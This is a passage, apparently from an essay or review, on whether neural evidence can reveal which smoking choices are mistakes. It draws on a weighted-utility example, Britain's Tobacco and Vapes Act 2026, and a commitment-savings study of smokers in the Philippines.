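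If all we know about the link is that the neural signal rises with the difference, we can use the order of the signals but not their sizes, so they give us an ordinal scale rather than a cardinal one. We then couldn't distinguish a model that predicts differences of −1 and −2 on two occasions from one that predicts −1 and −4.

So far nobody has separated the two accounts in this way. Researchers have mostly scanned people while they looked at pictures related to smoking, and haven't measured the relevant quantities while people decided whether to buy cigarettes.

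Even perfect neural recordings couldn't establish which choices are mistakes. Suppose smoking has a long-run utility of −4 and a short-run utility of 6, not smoking has 0 on both, and the smoker acts on a weighted average. With a weight of 0.8 on the long run, smoking gets 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2, so the smoker abstains. If a lighter lowers the weight to 0.3, smoking gets 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 6 = 3, and the smoker lights up. A scanner might one day detect the change in weight, but lighting up was a mistake only if the long-run utility is the one that counts. If only the short-run utility counts, abstaining was the mistake. Zhu points out that the standard of welfare plays no part in producing either the choices or the neural signals, so neither kind of data can identify it.

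One example is Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which uses date of birth to decide who may ever legally be sold tobacco. The government's assessment valued each year of healthy life at £70,000 and used no brain measurements. Zhu divides the case for such a policy into six steps and finds two that neural evidence could strengthen. It could confirm that a brain signal tracks the quantity in the model, and help decide between rival accounts of why young people start. It couldn't show that health is the right standard, or that treating people differently because of their date of birth is fair. Brain data would also add nothing where behaviour already reveals the size of people's mistakes, which can be enough information to set the best tax on a harmful product.

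Behaviour may also do more to separate the two accounts of smoking than Zhu allows. We can find out whether Sam made a mistake by saying that the green cream is wasabi and seeing whether Sam puts down the spoon. Information won't settle the smoker's case, but offering a way to commit to quitting might. In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About one in nine accepted. A smoker who is carrying out a consistent plan has no reason to put money at risk, whereas one who expects to give in to temptation does. The refusals are harder to interpret, since those smokers may have been content to smoke or may have expected to fail the test. Even for those who accepted, someone still has to decide whether their judgement when they opened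 the account or when they later want a cigarette is the better guide to what is good for them.
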